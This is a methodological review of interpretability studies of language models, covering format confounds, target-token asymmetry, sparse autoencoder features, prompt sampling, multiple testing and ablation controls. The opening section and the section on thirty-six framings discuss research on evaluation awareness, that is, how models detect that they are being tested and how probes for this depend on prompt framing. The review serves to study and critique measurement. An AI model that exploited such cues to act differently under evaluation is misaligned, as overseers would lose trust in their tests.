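Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same prompts to study models' answers rather than their activations. They measured how well models spot tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen request (0.5 for guessing). On ordinary chat transcripts, the best of 37 models reached 0.714. On the crossed prompts, the best reached 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of the models' apparent ability to spot tests therefore came from format.

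Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from a different set of questions in their original wording. The probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions, even though the rewording cut Gemma's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the model represents context independently of format. But the rewording preserved what each question was about, so a probe that relied on subject matter would also have scored well.

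### Reweighting to the same mixture of tokens

Sometimes the confound is in the tokens a model has to predict. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) perturbed a model's early or late layers and compared how much its predictions worsened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

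They perturbed either the first or the last third of the layers, moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average for that position in that corpus. The damage $D$ is the resulting drop in accuracy. With $E$ and $L$ for the early and late layers, and $G$ and $W$ for GSM8K and Wikitext, their early-late damage interaction is

$$I=[D_E(G)-D_E(W)]-[D_L(G)-D_L(W)]$$

A positive value means that the extra damage on GSM8K, relative to Wikitext, is greater from perturbing the early layers than from perturbing the late layers. A researcher could easily read this as a sign that early layers specialise in mathematics.

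The interaction was positive in all five models they tested. For three of these models, they then broke the results down by type of target token, the token the model is scored on predicting. Whitespace, such as a lone space before a number, made up 8% to 10% of the targets in GSM8K but less than 3% in Wikitext.

| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
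| Whitespace only | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, reweighted to Wikitext's mixture | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

Whitespace was the only type with a positive interaction, and excluding it reversed the overall result in all three models.

The whitespace values come from a gain in accuracy when the late layers were perturbed, not from damage to the early layers. On GSM8K, perturbing the late layers raised whitespace accuracy from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The perturbed models predicted a single space at 70% to 91% of all positions, so they were usually right when the target was a space. On Wikitext, they usually predicted a comma or "and", and whitespace accuracy changed by at most 16 percentage points. Damage from perturbing the late layers was therefore strongly negative on GSM8K whitespace, which makes the interaction positive.

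To reweight the results, Li and colleagues calculated an interaction $I_k$ for each of five types of target: whitespace, numbers, punctuation, function words and content words. They then averaged these using the same shares $q_k$ for both corpora, which removes the part of the gap that comes from the mix of types:

$$M=\sum_k q_k I_k$$

With Wikitext's shares, the result is negative for Qwen and Llama but still positive for Gemma. Whitespace is only 2.7% of Gemma's Wikitext targets, but its interaction is large enough to contribute about 0.019, which outweighs the −0.012 from the other types. Qwen's result changes sign with the choice of shares, from −0.012 with Wikitext's to +0.004 with those of the two corpora combined, in which 5.3% of targets are whitespace. When types have interactions of opposite sign, the separate values are more informative than any average of them.

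The same artefact that made the whitespace values positive may explain part of the remaining negative interactions, which could otherwise suggest that late layers specialise in mathematics. The largest are for punctuation, at −0.098 in Qwen and −0.198 in Llama. If a perturbed model often predicts a comma on Wikitext, it will get many of Wikitext's commas right, which pushes the interaction for punctuation down. For content words, the interaction is much closer to zero, between −0.008 and −0.002.

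This test was unusual because Li and colleagues compared the model's next-token prediction with the token three places ahead. They also tested ordinary next-token prediction, using a perturbation that mixes in activations from another text in the same corpus. In this second test, content words had a small positive interaction, of 0.009 to 0.015, in five models. The unperturbed models correctly predicted more of GSM8K's content words than of Wikitext's, so the perturbation could disrupt more correct predictions on GSM8K. When Li and colleagues separated the words the unperturbed model got right from those it got wrong, and gave each group the same weight in both corpora, the interaction was between −0.003 and 0.003 and no longer significant in any model.

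They also developed a way to spot risky comparisons before running a model. It uses only the tokenizer and measures how much two corpora differ in their share of whitespace targets, average characters per token, and mix of target types. A pair is high risk if the first corpus's whitespace share is at least 4.5 percentage points higher, its tokens average at least half a character shorter, and its mix of target types is sufficiently different. A pair is low risk if the whitespace shares are within 2 percentage points and the average token lengths are within 0.35 characters.

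Among pairs rated high or medium risk, all 14 positive interactions turned negative without whitespace, compared with 2 of 10 among the other pairs. The ratings also correctly predicted whether the effect would be concentrated on whitespace in all 15 new tests, which covered five pairs of corpora and three models. Li and colleagues call part of this evaluation exploratory because they chose the thresholds for a correct prediction after seeing the calibration results. GSM8K was also the first corpus in every high-risk pair, so the high rating has little support beyond one style of mathematics text.

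### Inserting tokens and paraphrasing

Researchers can also edit the text that seems to activate a unit or feature. If inserting a few of the suspected tokens into unrelated text activates it, the original task isn't necessary for activation. If it no longer activates when the text is paraphrased with the same reasoning but different wording, the reasoning isn't sufficient.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses both tests. The researchers compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with general web text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 sparse autoencoder features with the largest Cohen's d as candidates. A candidate counted as a reasoning feature only if it was active on reasoning, stayed inactive on non-reasoning text that contained similar phrases, and kept its activation when the reasoning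 was paraphrased.

The insertion test added each candidate's most activating tokens or short phrases to the web text in several ways. Some versions put three tokens at the start, while others scattered them, replaced existing words with them, or inserted them along with the words that usually precede them.

Inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of candidate features, but this range includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the strongest result from any insertion method. With a stricter threshold of d = 0.8, the proportion was 23% to 66% across the 14 combinations in the main results. Many features therefore respond strongly to a handful of tokens, but the 90% figure overstates how many do.

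The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had passed the insertion test. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each feature detected and write two kinds of counterexample. A text without reasoning counted if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it activated the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind, then classified the feature using all the results.

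None of the 248 features met all the criteria. Some responded to openings like "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". This is good reason to doubt that the features detect reasoning itself. The test is demanding, though, because a usually accurate feature can still fail on a few adversarial texts. Running the same procedure on features for something less controversial, such as French text, would show how often a good feature passes.

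The paper also offers a theoretical explanation for why sparse autoencoders might favour simple cues. Suppose that an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction $v_1$. The second part, $b\,g$, represents everything else about the reasoning and varies from text to text over $k-1$ other directions. Training a sparse autoencoder usually involves a penalty $\lambda$ on the total size of the feature activations. If all the directions are at right angles and each has its own feature, the best activation for feature $j$ is

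$$z_j=\operatorname{sign}(c_j)\,\max\!\left(|c_j|-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

where $c_j$ is how far $h$ extends in that direction. Every value shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and anything smaller than that disappears.

For example, suppose the cue has size 1 and the rest of the reasoning also has a typical total size of 1, spread over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has a typical value of only 0.1. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.3, the cue's feature still has an activation of 0.7, while a value in one of the other directions stays nonzero only about once in 370 cases. If the reasoning were spread over just four directions, more than half of the values would stay nonzero.

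The argument assumes that reasoning is spread thinly across many directions. If a model instead reasons by repeating a few operations, such as checking a result or carrying a digit, each operation could have its own stable direction and survive the penalty as easily as a cue does. The proof also analyses how a given set of features encodes an activation, not how training finds those features. The researchers describe it as motivation for their tests.

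If the theory is right, it also limits what we can conclude about specialisation from the negative result, because sparse autoencoders would miss thinly spread reasoning even if the model used separate components for it. The researchers acknowledge that many features together might represent reasoning, or that features might mix it with surface cues. Their tests are evidence against a single feature representing reasoning, but they don't rule out a specialised group of neurons like those Han and colleagues identified by attribution.

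### Differences that survived

Some differences survive good controls. Kryvosheieva and colleagues consistently found the same units using grammatical pairs that are almost identical in length and vocabulary. Software had generated these sentences from templates, so the researchers also selected units using other collections of sentences for two kinds of grammar, subject-verb agreement and long-distance dependencies such as those in questions. These collections differ in sentence length and in how they were made, but the units still overlapped significantly. A quirk of the templates is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the concern about improbable words remains.

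The neurons that Han and colleagues found for different kinds of reasoning also passed several controls, including one for the wording of the prompts. Difficulty is another possible confound, since a model might use different neurons when it is less certain. But the six models' average accuracy was similar in all four domains, from 81% on physical reasoning to 85% on language, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the grouping.

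Most of the neurons for all four domains were in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons also appeared in early ones. Averaging over a whole layer would hide most of the division between domains, and comparing early layers with late ones, as Li and colleagues did, would be a poor way to find it. Failing to find differences between layers is therefore only weak evidence against differences between individual neurons.

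*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a forum post from March 2026, makes a more ambitious claim. In its experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote about everyday topics, such as why the sky is blue, using five styles of reasoning: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical. The topics were the same for every style, and every response had to be in ordinary paragraphs. A classifier trained on statistics of the model's attention, stored attention data, internal states and output probabilities identified the style about 70% of the time on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 20% for guessing.

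The author also tested whether the classifier was merely detecting the instruction. In some runs, the system prompt specified Socratic reasoning but the user's message specified linear prose, and the model wrote linear prose. The classifier couldn't distinguish these runs from ordinary linear ones, which is good evidence that it wasn't detecting the system prompt. It could still have been detecting the generated text, since the model wrote linear prose in both kinds of run.

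The generated text is a serious confound, because a classifier using only word counts did almost as well overall as the internal statistics, at 68%. It identified contrastive reasoning 95% of the time, largely from words like "however", compared with 60% for the internal statistics. Socratic reasoning is the most promising exception, since the internal statistics identified it about 65% of the time, compared with 45% for word counts and 28% for a language model reading the text. But the test included only 18 Socratic texts, so these differences are uncertain.

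In a further comparison, a small neural network reached 78% accuracy with a version of the internal statistics and only 14% with word counts. The low score probably reflects overfitting, since the network's accuracy with word counts was 86 points higher on the training topics than on new ones. The simpler classifier had already found much of the information in the text. The experiment suggests that internal statistics may carry some information about Socratic reasoning that is hard to extract from the text. Showing that this information reflects a different computation would require more samples and a comparison in which different styles of reasoning produce the same words.

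### When matching removes the task

One objection to all these controls is that they can remove the task along with the confound, since digits are part of arithmetic and brackets are part of code. Statisticians call this controlling for a mediator, because the task determines which tokens appear and those tokens affect the activation.

The objection also applies to predictability. A model predicts "4" after "2 + 2 =" because it can do the sum, so correcting for predictability may remove the effect of the arithmetic. Li and colleagues' final adjustment is open to this objection. They separated content words by whether the unperturbed model predicted them correctly, but a model may predict more words correctly in mathematical solutions partly because it processes mathematics well. Their whitespace result is safer, since a perturbed model that predicts a space almost everywhere isn't doing mathematics.

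The best way to address prompt confounds is to keep the tokens the same and change the task. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3". One task was to calculate the answer, and another was to spell out the expression in words. The numbers and symbols were the same in both, so they can't explain a difference between the tasks. Kisako and colleagues also tested calculation with the expressions written in words, which changes the tokens but not the calculation.

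For each task, the researchers found a circuit containing the most important 2.5% of the model's connections, then tested it on the other tasks. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model does on a corrupted input, and 1 means it fully restores normal performance. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B, with a circuit for subject-verb agreement for comparison.

| Circuit found for | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Spelling out |
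|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Each of the two calculation circuits performs the other's task almost as well as its own, so neither depends much on whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Both are much worse at spelling out expressions than the circuit found for that task. Some of the difference between calculating and spelling out therefore remains when the expressions are identical.

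The separation is much weaker in the other direction. The circuit for spelling out scores 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the calculation circuit's score. Across the five models, this proportion ranges from 61% to 85%. Both tasks require reading the expression, so their circuits could plausibly overlap a lot. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit for each task that scored at least 0.85 on that task, the circuits for spelling out became worse at calculation. They suggest that the original circuits included unnecessary connections. But a smaller circuit will tend to do worse on any task, so this result doesn't settle how much the two tasks share.

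The tasks still differ in their instructions and in the kind of answer they require. The main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, so to spell out "2 * 12 + 3" the model needed only to produce "two" and could ignore the rest of the expression, which it can't do when calculating. Kisako and colleagues checked the circuits from Qwen3-8B on complete answers and found broadly similar results for spelling out, but they had selected those circuits using first tokens.

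De Varda and colleagues got a less clear result when they changed the tokens but kept the calculation the same. The neurons they found for sums in digits and for sums in English words had an average Jaccard index of 0.145, so about a quarter of each set was also in the other. The index was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 expected by chance. Most of the important neurons were therefore specific to one way of writing the sum.

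However, the models often failed when the sums were in words. Their median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. Some of the overlap may be missing only because the models weren't actually adding. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The sums Kisako and colleagues used were easier for their two largest models, which solved 77% and 85% of them in words. This may be one reason their circuits carried over from digits to words so much better.

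## Whether there are enough prompts for the number of units tested

A study of how a model handles a category of prompts, such as arithmetic, can test only a sample of that category. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used two prompts per category, which they list as a limitation. With so few prompts, a quirk of wording can look like a property of the category. In studies that test a hundred thousand individual units, some units will also seem selective by chance.

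### Prompts as a random factor

Psychologists faced the sampling problem when they used words as stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for the same brain-imaging paper. In the first, a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs, a claim about thousands of words, most of which the study did not test.

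In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the unjustified step from a claim about the words tested to a claim about words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment. Two experimenters each draw a random list of nouns and verbs and test people on it. Both find a significant difference between nouns and verbs, but in opposite directions. Both results might replicate with new participants and the same lists. The statistical tests account for chance in the choice of participants but not in the choice of words.

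Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend a mixed model that allows for both. Applied to language models, it could be

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_j+m_i+c_ix_j+p_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is an activation statistic for model $i$ on prompt $j$, $x_j$ is 1 for arithmetic and 0 for stories, and $\beta_1$ is the average difference between the categories. $m_i$ and $c_i$ let each model have its own baseline and its own category difference, $p_j$ is the effect of prompt $j$ shared by all the models, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. Treating prompts as a random factor means treating the $p_j$ as draws from a population and estimating how much they vary, and leaving the $p_j$ out of the model commits Clark's fallacy.

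*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar statistical model to compare language models' scores on a benchmark, with random effects for questions and for clusters of related questions. Every language model answers the same questions, so a hard question lowers all the scores and its effect largely cancels out of the comparison. Prompt effects don't cancel when we compare categories, because each prompt belongs to only one category.

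Suppose a unit's average activation varies between prompts of the same category with a standard deviation of 1, and that single tokens vary around their prompt's average with a standard deviation of 3. With $m$ prompts of $T$ tokens in each category, the standard error of the difference between categories is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(1+\frac{9}{T}\right)}$$

Two prompts of 100 tokens per category give a standard error of 1.04. Making each prompt 10,000 tokens long lowers it only to 1.00, while using 20 prompts of 100 tokens lowers it to 0.33. A researcher who treated the 200 tokens in each category as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.31. If the categories didn't differ, this researcher would find a difference significant at the 5% level more than half the time. With the 10,000-token prompts, this false positive rate would rise to about 95%.

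Testing more models has the same limitation. Suppose two categories don't differ, but the choice of prompts shifts the measured gap between them by a shared amount in every model, with a standard deviation of 1, and each model adds its own variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. Six models will then all agree on which category is higher about 55% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. This is another reason not to read much into all six of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's models having their highest entropy on mathematics.

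Westfall and colleagues found large effects of this kind in real brain data. In one experiment, 111 people viewed 20 faces and three geometric shapes. The standard analysis found a much stronger response to faces than to shapes in the amygdala, a region associated with emotion, with a z-score of 26. Treating the pictures as a random factor reduced this to 2.8. The z-score for angry against fearful faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7. The number of brain regions that responded differently to faces and shapes at z = 3 fell from 59 out of 100 to two. The correction made little difference when the sample of stimuli was large. The average z fell by only 4% for mental arithmetic problems drawn from a pool of more than 7,000, but by 45% for a language task that gave nearly everyone the same six stimuli.

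Averaging over prompts and testing across models ignores the variation between prompts, and doing the reverse ignores the variation between models. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated the equivalent tests for people and words and found that, in extreme cases, false positives could be at least ten times as common as intended.

The mixed model can also miss a real effect. The brain's fusiform face area had the strongest response to faces in the standard analysis but failed the corrected test because its response varied so much from face to face. Similarly, a neuron that helps only with carrying digits would respond to only some sums, so it might fail a general test for arithmetic.

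Prompts don't always need to be a random factor. A study of single-digit addition can include all 100 sums, although the wording around them is still a choice. More prompts can't fix a bad contrast. If the arithmetic prompts are all longer than the stories, using a thousand of them will only give a more precise estimate of the effect of length. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that advice to use many stimuli tends to treat any set of stimuli as a random sample. It argues for choosing stimuli that have their effect for the hypothesised reason.

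Most localizers avoid the worst version of the fallacy because they reduce each prompt to one number and calculate $t$ across prompts. But if all the prompts use the same template, adding more items can't show whether the result holds for other templates.

### Thirty-six framings of the same task

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much one such choice can matter when probing for evaluation awareness, as Devbunova did. The usual method finds a direction in activation space by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. The direction's score is the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 on 400 labelled test items, taken at the best layer, so 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect separation. Two earlier studies had used such scores to test whether larger models are more aware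 of being evaluated, and found opposite trends.

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, then combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in every framing. The experiments covered ten models, but the main analysis of model size used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the scores of these four models when the evaluation framing was always a trial monitored by human supervisors and only the deployment framing changed. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

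| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with size if they happened to choose the first framing, and that it shrinks if they chose the last. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

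Four points are very few for a correlation, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. But the trends aren't just noise from the choice of test items. Noël split the items into random halves and calculated each pair's trend on both. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of items in each half. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative trends, though most were positive.

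The directions themselves also depended on the framing. Over all ten models, directions built from the same pair of framings but different task items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. This is so high partly by design, since the same task text appears on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels. For different pairs of framings, the cosine similarity was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. That is well above zero, so the framings do share something. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all of them, 40% to one specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% to one specific to the deployment framing.

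Only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores came from consistent differences between the models. Much more came from the interaction between model and framing, which means that different framings ranked the models differently. Noël uses these components to estimate how reliably a study with $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of items would rank models:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mf}^2/k+\sigma_{mi}^2/n+\sigma_r^2/(kn)}$$

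Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the variances of the model-by-framing and model-by-item interactions, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the residual variance. With a single framing, $R$ is 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54, still below the conventional standard of 0.80, because these four models differ little on average.

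The exact shares deserve little weight because they come from only four models. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, where Noël estimates that ten framings would be enough to reach 0.80. Noël also tried 12 versions of the procedure, varying details that published descriptions leave out, such as whether to discard whitespace tokens before averaging. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

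Noël also tested how well a direction would score if it carried no information about evaluation. One of the earlier studies had built its direction from 204 pairs of prompts. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$, the control direction is

$$d=\frac{1}{204}\sum_{i=1}^{204}s_i(a_i-b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The random signs remove any consistent difference between the two kinds of prompt, but everything else about the method stays the same. These meaningless directions scored, on average, between 70% and 116% of the published values, depending on the model and the prompt layout. They do so well partly because the test items are easy to separate by surface form. The items labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, and a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. Taking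 the best of many layers raises the control's score further. A published score of 0.19 therefore means little until we know what a meaningless direction would get.

These results don't show that models fail to represent evaluation, and their numbers don't apply to task categories. Arithmetic and fiction differ far more than two descriptions of a chat session, so the difference in their activations should be more consistent across wordings. Noël's most striking result also concerns trends across models, while most localizer studies compare categories within one model. The lesson about sampling still applies, however. If a study puts 500 sums into one template, its results could depend on the template, and adding 500 more sums to the same template wouldn't reveal this. Han and colleagues' design is stronger in this respect because it includes 20 different formal reasoning tasks, so we can see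 how much the important neurons vary from task to task.

### More than a hundred thousand tests

If none of Llama-3-8B's 131,072 units responded differently to two categories, a test at the 5% level would still select about 6,550 of them on average. The number in any one study could be far from this, because correlated units tend to pass or fail together.

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the top 1% of units. This always gives about 1,310 units, even if the data are pure noise, so the number selected is not evidence of specialisation. The selected units can also have high scores by chance alone. With ten prompts per set, the top 1% of units in noise would have a Cohen's d of at least about 1.1, which would normally count as a very large effect.

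In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with an untrained BERT model, whose weights are random. It ran 300 film reviews through the model and tested many components of the activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several components passed the 5% significance threshold.

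The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 131,072 units, 5% becomes about 0.00004%, which nearly rules out false positives but can miss many real differences. False-discovery correction instead limits the expected share of selected units that are false positives. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the $N$ units' p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

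$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{N}\,q$$

It then selects the first $k$ units. Suppose $q$ is 5% and 10,000 of the 131,072 units have p-values below 0.0038. Noise alone would put about 500 units below that threshold, which is 5% of 10,000, so the procedure selects all 10,000. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a false-discovery correction when measuring how selective each layer was, but not when choosing the top 1% of units.

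Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix invalid p-values or remove confounds between the prompt sets. If a researcher has treated tokens as independent, many units will have p-values that are too small and will pass the correction. Units that track prompt length will also pass if the two sets differ in length, because these units do respond differently to them.

### Shuffled labels and held-out prompts

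A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. The researcher shuffles the category labels among the prompts, repeats the whole analysis, and records a summary such as the largest $t$ of any unit. Doing this $B$ times shows what the method finds when the labels mean nothing. If $b$ of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Shuffling the labels leaves each prompt's activations intact, so the test preserves the correlations between units. Taking the largest $t$ across all units in each shuffle also corrects for the number of units tested. If groups of prompts share a template, the labels should be shuffled by group.

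Permuting the category labels across prompts also shows when there are too few prompts. With two prompts in each of two categories, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 1/6. Adding models or tokens doesn't lower this minimum, because all activations from the same prompt must be relabelled together. Four prompts per category allow 70 assignments, which lowers the minimum to 1/70.

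Shuffling labels tests whether the two sets of prompts differ at all in the model's activations. To find out whether training produced the difference, researchers can compare the model with copies that have random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for linear probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes at every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. A random network still gives different activations to different words, which may be enough to recognise many negative reviews. Comparing a model with random copies therefore helps guard against confounds as well as chance, although a trained model can also learn to track surface properties.

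The remaining safeguard is to select units on one half of the prompts and measure them on the other. Units selected because of noise will have an average difference of about zero on the new prompts, however large their original scores. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this in their ablations, and AlKhamissi and colleagues measured their language units' responses to new stimuli.

The way researchers split the prompts determines what the test can show. In Noël's experiment, a random split of the task items would have made the measurement look almost perfect, with a cosine of 0.9995 between the two halves, while splitting by framing would have exposed the problem. For task categories, this means keeping whole templates or datasets for the second half, so that a unit selected on sums in one layout is tested on sums in another.

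## Whether removing selected units harms only their own task

Measuring units on new prompts shows whether they respond reliably. Researchers have to remove the units to find out which tasks, if any, depend on them. A large drop in performance on the task the units were selected for isn't enough evidence of specialisation, because removing an important part of a network can damage many abilities.

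### What a double dissociation requires

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. If a patient can't calculate after a stroke but still speaks well, the stroke may have damaged a region specialised for arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile than speech and suffer first in most injuries. A second patient who speaks poorly but still calculates well makes the fragility explanation much less likely. Together, the two cases are called a double dissociation. The equivalent in a language model is that removing one set of units harms task 1 more than task 2, while removing another set harms task 2 more.

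The table gives invented losses of accuracy, in percentage points, for one model with a double dissociation and one with general damage.

| Units removed | Dissociation: arithmetic | Dissociation: grammar | General damage: arithmetic | General damage: grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 | 3 | 30 | 15 |
| Set B | 4 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

In the model with general damage, removing either set harms arithmetic twice as much as grammar, and removing set A does one and a half times as much harm as removing set B on every task. In both models, a researcher who removed only set A would conclude that it specialises in arithmetic.

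We can write this kind of general damage as $D_{u,k}=s_u f_k$, where $D_{u,k}$ is the loss on task $k$ after removing set $u$, $s_u$ is how destructive the removal is, and $f_k$ is how fragile the task is. The two differences that matter are then

$$D_{A,1}-D_{A,2}=s_A(f_1-f_2),\qquad D_{B,2}-D_{B,1}=-s_B(f_1-f_2)$$

These always have opposite signs, so this kind of damage can't produce a double dissociation. Their sum, which statisticians call the interaction, is $(s_A-s_B)(f_1-f_2)$. It can easily be positive, and is 5 in the example. A positive interaction is therefore weaker evidence than a double dissociation.

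Comparing tasks can still mislead if one task fails early and the other fails late but completely. Suppose mild damage lowers arithmetic scores by 20 points and grammar scores by 5, while severe damage lowers them by 40 and 50. This fits the definition of a double dissociation, although the two removals differ only in severity. A study can rule this out by also comparing the two removals on each task. Set A should harm arithmetic more than set B does, and set B should harm grammar more. If the removals differed only in severity, the more severe one would do at least as much harm to both tasks.

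### Outlier dimensions and the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues showed that zeroing their language units did far more damage than zeroing random units. Hanna and colleagues object that the language units may be outlier dimensions, which have values up to 20 times as large as the others in their layer. Even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the contrast between sentences and non-words picks out such units, zeroing them would damage language along with everything else. Hanna and colleagues base this objection on earlier findings about outliers and did not check whether the language units include any.

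Hanna and colleagues suggest that large units are likely to be selected because of their size, but the localizer ranks units by Welch's $t$, which doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their spread by 20, so $t$ stays the same. An outlier dimension is selected only if it responds consistently to the contrast.

The localizer might well select outlier dimensions, since many of them are related to common tokens, as Macocco and colleagues found, and sentences contain far more common tokens than lists of non-words do. It can also select the same coordinate once per layer. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, five outlier coordinates could therefore make up 160 units, nearly as many as the smallest set that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed (0.125% of units).

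A small random control set would usually miss the outlier units. If there were 160 of them among 131,072 units, a random 0.125% would contain 0.2 on average. Larger sets are more likely to include one, and one may be enough to do serious damage, because zeroing a coordinate in any layer erases what all the earlier layers have added to it. If an outlier coordinate runs through 32 layers, the chance of zeroing it in at least one layer is about 28% with a random 1% of units and 81% with a random 5%. This could help explain why zeroing a random 5% of units did so much more damage than zeroing a random 1% in the models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, though removing five times as many ordinary units would also do more damage.

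A better control would match each language unit with another unit in the same layer whose activations have a similar average size and spread. If the language units include the only outliers in a layer, those outliers have no match, and researchers would have to leave them out of both sets. If removing the remaining language units still did much more damage than removing their matches, that would answer the objection.

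AlKhamissi and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest is the mean ablation by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, whose co-author Greta Tuckute also worked on the language network. Ablating the selected units this way still had a somewhat larger effect than ablating random ones. But the experiment hardly tests the objection, because it used a single mean for all units. That mean is likely to be close to zero, since positive and negative activations largely cancel, so giving an outlier this value would be almost as drastic as zeroing it.

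### Zero, mean and resampled values

How far an ablation moves a unit from its normal value depends on the replacement. If a unit's activation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts, the average squared change is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \text{own mean: } \sigma^2,\qquad \text{value from a random prompt: } 2\sigma^2$$

The last option is called resampling. The table gives the square root of these figures for two units that vary equally but have different means.

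| Replacement | Ordinary unit (mean 0.5, standard deviation 2) | Outlier (mean 100, standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.1 | 100.0 |
| Its own mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Its value on a random prompt | 2.8 | 2.8 |

For the ordinary unit, the choice of replacement value hardly matters. Zeroing the outlier changes it 50 times as much as setting it to its mean, and nearly all of that change comes from removing a constant. Resampling changes a unit slightly more than using the mean does, but always gives it a value that the network has produced. If researchers take all the values from the same prompt, the combination is also realistic, whereas the network may never produce a thousand units all at their means.

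Mean ablation can also fail if the mean is taken across all token positions. Suppose a unit's activation is 1,000 on the first token and 0 on the other nine. The mean is 100, so replacing every activation with it removes most of the large value and adds 100 at the other nine positions. Using a separate mean for the first token avoids this.

Han and colleagues avoided zeroing as their main method because of Hanna and colleagues' criticism. If an outlier has an activation of 100 on both versions of a problem, swapping its activation between them changes nothing, and attribution patching wouldn't select it. General damage from outliers therefore probably doesn't explain Han and colleagues' results.

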